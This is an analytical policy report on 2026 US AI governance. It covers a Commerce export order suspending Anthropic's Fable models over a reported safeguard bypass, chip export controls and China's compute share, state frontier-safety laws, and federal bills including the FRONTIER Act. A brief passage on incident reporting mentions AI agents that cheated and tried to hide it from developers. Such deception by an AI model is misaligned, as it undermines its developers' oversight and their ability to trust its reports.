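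By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and these then go to Opus 4.8, an older model. This change is the clearest sign that the order affected a safeguard, because Anthropic had called the original finding minor and probably would not have accepted the extra blocking so quickly without the order.

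It is harder to know how much the order changed Anthropic's relations with the government. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. But it described these commitments as a mix of new proposals and work begun nearly two years earlier. Lutnick's summary, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, included cooperation on the release of "future models", so the company's obligations, at least as he understood them, outlasted the order.

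Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any authority for mandatory preclearance, but Fable had now gone through a very similar process under another law. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

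### Whether using a model is an export

Under American export rules, a company can export technology without sending anything abroad. Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer who works in its San Francisco office on a temporary visa. Legally, Northlake has exported the code to Canada, in what lawyers call a "deemed export". It would not be one if the engineer were a permanent U.S. resident.

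Commerce usually adds controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes export controls on AI models and on access to them as unprecedented.

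Rozenshtein separates three things such a control might cover. The first is the model's weights. These clearly count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees. The second is particular answers. If a model explained how to build a hacking tool that is itself under export control, the explanation might count as controlled technology. Lutnick's letter, however, covered the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers, so even a Canadian who wanted Fable's help with a recipe needed a licence.

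The legal argument is weakest for access to the running model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is one. The user never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes the bill as a sign that existing law may not cover such use.

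Commerce could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model. In a process called distillation, a developer trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still exclude finished programs from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a chatbot.

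The letter's scope is also a problem, because the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while his order applied to all foreigners. Commerce might have had a firmer basis if it had put model weights on its published control list. The Biden administration had created such a listing, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

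On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the review and public notice process that the law requires before the government identifies a new technology for control. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what evidence he had and whether other developers' models could do the same things. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global.

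Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, written afterwards, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation but negotiated this time. It had taken Anthropic 17 days to get an injunction against the Pentagon, and the export order lasted 18, so even a successful lawsuit might not have brought Fable back any sooner.

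### A safety measure or pressure on a critic

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived, so some observers saw the order as another punishment. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes "bad blood" between the two sides. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

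Officials described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. He said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. When a congresswoman asked Kessler about reports of Jassy's warning, he would neither confirm nor deny them. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. That answers the suggestion that Amazon's complaint was enough by itself, but it doesn't directly address the charge of retaliation.

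The public technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross asking them to lift the restrictions and warning that losing the models could weaken American defences. The number of signatories later passed 100. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report on the bypass, told The Atlantic that the behaviour looked like ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*.

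Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the report's one example of an attack. If the company is right, the order did not keep that ability from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. The tests couldn't rule out that a similar method would unlock more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic itself considered the model beneath Fable's safeguards too dangerous for general release.

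That possibility is the best argument for the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that a fast, broad suspension is the conservative choice, because officials can restore a model if they were wrong but can't take back what foreigners have already learned from it. This argument would justify a short pause while experts checked the report. It is a weaker defence of an 18-day suspension, and it does not explain why the letter did not include the evidence when the company had to fix the fault.

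Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the federal testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had said that Commerce makes such assessments at CAISI. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable before launch and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. If they are accurate, either Amazon's report changed officials' minds within three days, or the officials who made the decision gave other concerns more weight than the testers' findings.

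Retaliation alone does not explain the events well. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to invent a problem. The White House first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and Lutnick lifted the order once Anthropic had added a safeguard. By the end of June, OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, so the administration's concern extended beyond Anthropic. Most likely, officials were worried about hacking, and the existing conflict made them less willing to trust Amodei when he said the weakness was minor. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable probably also mattered, since OpenAI agreed to a request and received no such order.

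### Power over release and power over training

The administration showed that it can take a leading American model off the market within hours, without a new law or a hearing. This power is greatest over models that run on the developer's own servers. Fable ran on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could switch it off everywhere at once, but a developer can't do that once people have downloaded a model's weights.

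The order's reach also depended on Anthropic being unable to tell which users were foreigners. If developers start to verify nationality, a similar letter could leave a model available to Americans, and officials who wanted to stop it completely would need another legal basis. Verification would be expensive and unpopular with customers, but a company that feared another shutdown might adopt it anyway.

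Officials have since used the episode as a warning. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order. A developer can still decline a review, but it has to consider what Commerce might do when the model launches. Altman, whose company went along with the government's request, said he supported extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

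Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for a government power to block releases. But Anthropic wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not follow those principles. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

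None of this shows that the executive can stop a company from training a model. The letter named two finished models and did not prohibit Anthropic from starting another training run. Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using Fable to help build a successor. A company that trains a model in the United States and doesn't show it to any foreigners hasn't exported anything, even under Commerce's broad theory.

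Export law could still slow training by restricting which of a company's staff can work on a model. Suppose Northlake has 200 researchers, 80 of them foreign citizens without permanent residence. If Commerce required a licence to share the next model's weights with foreigners, those 80 would have to stop working on it until their licences arrived. This theory is legally stronger than the one about customers, because people who handle weights receive the technology. But Rozenshtein warns that such a requirement could exclude the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and, over time, drive away the foreign talent American laboratories depend on.

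The administration's arrangements for models still in training are voluntary. Under the June order, a developer may ask officials to assess an unfinished model. The September accord also covers training, as Crowell & Moring note, but companies joined it by choice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault during a training run, the company will still decide whether to stop the run.

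## Do chip export controls change who builds frontier AI?

The Commerce Department's application of export law to Anthropic's models was legally new. The department has much clearer authority to use that law to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, as it has done since October 2022. The chip controls are an attempt to influence who builds frontier AI. They don't add safeguards to any model or limit how fast American developers can advance.

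### Why chips are a point of control

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips running together for weeks or months, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of these chips. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a market note from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's market share at over 80%. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

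American law covers much of this supply chain, even outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made abroad can fall under American controls if its maker used American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need the U.S. government's permission to send a chip to Shenzhen. The controls still apply after a foreign company builds the chip into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

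Controls on finished chips limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy now, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how much they can make for themselves later.

### From the 2022 rule to the H200

In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for sending China the strongest AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The chip rule applied to processors that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a modified chip with the same speed but slower connections. The Commerce Department restricted that chip too in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with a much weaker one, the H20. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 of the earlier modified chips to train V3, the model underlying the R1 system that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

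The Trump administration changed direction several times in 2025. In April it stopped sales of the H20 to China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In May it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In December Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The plan included a 25% fee for the U.S. government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

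A rule issued in January 2026 put the decision into effect. Officials now considered such licences case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reported that the buyer had to screen its customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely in China, China would probably overtake the United States.

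### What the licensing records show

Commerce normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the export control statute to publish the applications for China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. But some approved buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after they had their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia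 and AMD chips for China* (2026).

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that very few had shipped. One reason was that the Chinese government also required import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had let ByteDance and Tencent bring in a limited number. The U.S. had allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

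Washington had therefore loosened its controls, but little additional computing power had reached China. The chip totals measure what American officials were willing to allow, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese developers received.

### Smuggling and renting

A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips directly may get them through a company in another country, which orders servers for its own data centre and sends them on. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, of doing this. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List on 23 November 2026.

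The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says that Nvidia asked to use what the committee calls "possible" smuggling fronts in its sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia says the approvals it received came with strict conditions.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power without moving any chips. Commerce's October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

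A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of rental. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 of them would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the FRONTIER Act. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to adapt an existing model or run a modest service. It couldn't get around the limit by splitting a training run between sites, because data centres that share a workload count as one.

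Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their shipments. To close a route through foreign factories, it requires a licence before they supply advanced chips that Chinese companies designed.

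Companies reacted within days. Samsung and TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The cancellation is direct evidence that export controls changed Moonshot's plans, though the company may find the computing power elsewhere.

The new rule's legal basis is uncertain because it reverses Commerce's earlier position on cloud computing. The department had supported a bill to bring remote access under export law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Commerce, which has to enforce the new rule, also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release.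 WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

### The chip measures in the defense bill

Congress can make controls harder to reverse by writing them into law. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for advanced chips over customers in China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out of the annual defense bill. According to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million on that campaign.

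Three other measures were close to inclusion in this year's defense bill by 4 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track exported chips or check on them in inventories.
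- The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies anyway.

The Overwatch Act began as Mast's response to the H200 decision. His first version would have given Congress 30 days to review each sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition. It then made no progress for months, until a scandal in November led Huang to resign for 11 days and drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with China.

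By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add all three measures to the defense bill. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 4 December, none of the three had become law. Negotiators had not released the final bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. Trump could also veto it, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century and overrode his veto of one in January 2021.

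The Overwatch ban would change less at first than its name suggests, because Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China and the H200 falls below the limit. But it would be harder to undo than a Commerce rule, which a President can reverse within months, as happened with the H20. Only Congress could lift the ban before it expired. Lau and colleagues described an earlier draft that would have made the ban permanent. The bill's language on remote use would also give Commerce clearer authority for its rental rule.

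Tracking chips could make smuggling harder to hide. One method times how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, when the bill was close to passage and Huang was about to testify, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips. The prospect of a law probably led Nvidia to act before Congress voted.

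### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15%. MUFG gives the United States 75% and China 15% for 2025–26, citing the research group Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch estimate of 70% and 15%, and reports that the RAND Corporation thinks the American advantage in large clusters of the best chips could be tenfold. The shares given by MUFG and Tao are not independent, since both rely on Epoch. An Epoch dataset from March 2025 showed a nearly eightfold gap but covered only 10% to 20% of the world's clusters by performance, according to the website *US vs China*.

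Researchers compare different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", which means dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Companies have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that also uses Epoch's data. If China has 15% of them, it has about three million. The 880,000 chips that Commerce approved, each at least as fast as an H100, would have added nearly 30% to that, and the 3.4 million that companies asked for would have more than doubled it.

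Rental makes all these totals uncertain. The same post estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents from cloud providers, which don't publish the figure. China would have the use of about 18% of the world's total at the low end and 60% at the high end. The higher share is hard to believe, but public data can't rule it out. The November rule may narrow the range, because under it chip exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers.

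The gap between models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Because the earlier figure is a range, the two may not come from the same tests. Epoch has estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. Many of these are Chinese. Britain's AI Security Institute has put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

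These measures leave out models that companies have not released. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, for example, a ranking of public models would have understated the American lead. A lag in open models can overstate that lead if a Chinese company keeps its best model private.

### Why a small gap does not show that controls failed

A country can have far fewer chips than its rival and still trail by only a few months, because computing power grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Chinese models could therefore be close to U.S. ones, as people who think export controls have failed often point out, even if the controls have left China with far fewer chips.

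Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both quadruple their chips every year, while better methods halve the computing needed for any given result. What each can do with its chips then grows eightfold a year. If the Chinese developer has one fifth as many chips, it will reach the American's present position once it has grown fivefold, which takes about nine months (ln is the natural logarithm):

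ln 5 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.77 years

Suppose that without export controls it would have had half as many chips as the American. Its lag would have been ln 2 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 0.33 years, or four months, so the controls would be responsible for five of the nine months. Someone who saw only a nine-month gap, and remembered a longer one from a few years earlier, might still conclude that the controls had done nothing.

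Chinese developers can shorten the lag in ways this calculation leaves out. They can train on American models' answers, rent chips abroad, or put most of their computing power into one model while American companies spread theirs over several. A small gap could also reflect loopholes in the export controls, which would be as much a reason to close the loopholes as to drop the controls. Computing power also matters after training, because a developer with less of it may serve far fewer customers or run far fewer AI agents on research, even if its model is nearly as good as its rival's.

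A large gap in chips doesn't prove that controls work, either. American companies have much more money to spend, so they would probably own more chips even if Nvidia could sell to anyone. The 3.4 million chips that Chinese buyers requested, far more than they could get, are the best available clue to how many China would have had without the controls. But companies may ask for extra when they expect officials to cut the number, and some may have asked two suppliers for the same capacity. Vishal Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that ByteDance had approvals for similar numbers of chips from Nvidia and AMD.

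After a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies in April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford (2026), the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said chip export controls had strengthened America's advantage. Both men support tighter controls, and the public can't examine what they heard.

The November rule offers a better test. Some Chinese developers relied on rented American chips, while others train mainly on Chinese ones. If the renters fall further behind the frontier during 2027 while the others keep pace, the rule will be the likely cause. If both groups fall behind equally, the cause is probably something else. The comparison would need at least one new generation of models from each group, and it would fail if the renters had stockpiled chips or found new suppliers.

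The lag may also change. Tao reports a projection by the market research firm IDC that implies China's computing power will grow about 39% a year from the end of 2025 to 2028. If American developers' computing power keeps growing much faster than that, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen. If the gap stays at a few months despite that faster growth, chips matter less than supporters of export controls assume.

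### Whether controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Nvidia's Huang has argued for years that export controls hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. The developer's engineers also write software for Huawei's chips, so switching back later becomes expensive. On this argument, controls give the United States a few years' advantage but leave China with a supplier that Washington can't influence. James found that by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market and that Nvidia's H200 had arrived too late to change this.

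Supporters of controls reply that China's wish to make its own advanced chips doesn't mean it can. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast says that China can't make them without American and allied machines, and probably won't be able to for years. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, so it already wanted independence before the controls, though they probably made that wish more urgent.

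When Washington offered China a better chip, the H200, in 2026, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own suppliers, and Chinese customers did not return to Nvidia in large numbers. This weakens the case for selling. Huang's side can answer that Beijing had already learned from three years of controls not to depend on American supply.

The argument also applies differently to chips and chipmaking machines. Selling China finished chips takes customers away from Huawei, but selling it machines helps Huawei's manufacturers. Someone worried about Chinese self-sufficiency could therefore favour selling H200s and still vote for the MATCH Act. Machine controls have drawbacks too. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and a foreign toolmaker that resents American rules has a reason to design American parts out of its products.

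How much the risk matters depends on when AI becomes decisive. An official who expects AGI by 2032, as most of the surveyed security practitioners do, may accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 to slow Chinese progress now. If AI instead takes decades to transform the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a lead of several months matters much less and is harder to justify if it means a lasting loss of the Chinese market.

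## Can Congress and the states pass rules that bind?

Washington has changed its chip controls several times since 2022 because the executive branch wrote most of them and could rewrite them. Its rules for American AI developers have been even less durable.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

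If Commerce had finished the regulation, Trump's officials would normally have had to propose a repeal and consider public comments. If Congress had passed a statute, Trump would have needed both chambers to repeal it. Neither had happened, so the reporting duty ended after less than 15 months.

### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and assess the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

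The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists both among "closely related" frontier safety statutes.

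There is little evidence that these laws have changed how companies build models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by 2024, before any state required one. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, but this changed only its paperwork. Two months later, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. SB 53 did not prevent this because it lets developers decide what result, if any, would make them stop.

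The law can still give a company's own promises legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without protections that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A company that fears such accusations might keep its promises more carefully, but it might also make vaguer ones.

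Better evidence may come from incident reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, but the state must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

### The campaign against state laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to that year's defense bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then signed an order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

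The order could not displace a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and Congress has passed little AI law that a state law could conflict with. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

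In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The proposal also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). If Congress followed both recommendations, developers might escape state rules without facing many federal ones.

Colorado is the clearest case of a state backing down. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

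The lawsuits probably influenced the outcome but can't explain all of it. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, months before Trump's order. The law dealt mainly with how businesses use AI, so Colorado's retreat is weak evidence of whether California would give up SB 53.

In May 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. A single federal ceiling on state rules could do what opponents of state regulation would otherwise have to achieve state by state.

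### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill with the most support from both parties began as a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. It also offered $300 million over three years to CAISI, the federal testing office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

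Safety advocates objected at once. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would replace a floor with "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

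Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the bill to June, but that was the month of the earlier draft.

The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a risk report when it releases a new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed verification organisation that can inspect its records at any time. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic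 risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Commerce gave Anthropic no such hearing before its export order took effect in June.

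The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might stop Commerce from using export law against another model on the same ground. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue is a different ground.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers more incidents than California's SB 53 does. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model, while SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack even though no injuries were known. The attack might still qualify under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers, since the agents tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent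 AI* (2026).

The bill is less strict about how much danger is acceptable. It counts a developer's protections as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could therefore justify a substantial chance of disaster, and honest assessors could disagree about the size of both the benefits and the risk.

Officials may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods produced equally dangerous models below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

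A violation of the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or about 5%, and wilful violations would be crimes. Several violations at once could multiply these amounts. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the reporting and audit rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on a President who opposes them, but only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

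### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to stop some AI development altogether. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, and introduced it on 23 September.

The Sanders bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Congress would therefore affect the length of the pause whenever it set the department's budget.

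| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more for the pause; any superintelligence for the ban |
| Main duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, depending on the developer's size | Stop advanced development, then get a charter and federal approval before deployment |
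| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders of up to 45 or 90 days | Refusal of approval, or an order to disconnect, change or disable it |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day per violation, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison, loss of authorisation and forfeiture of assets |

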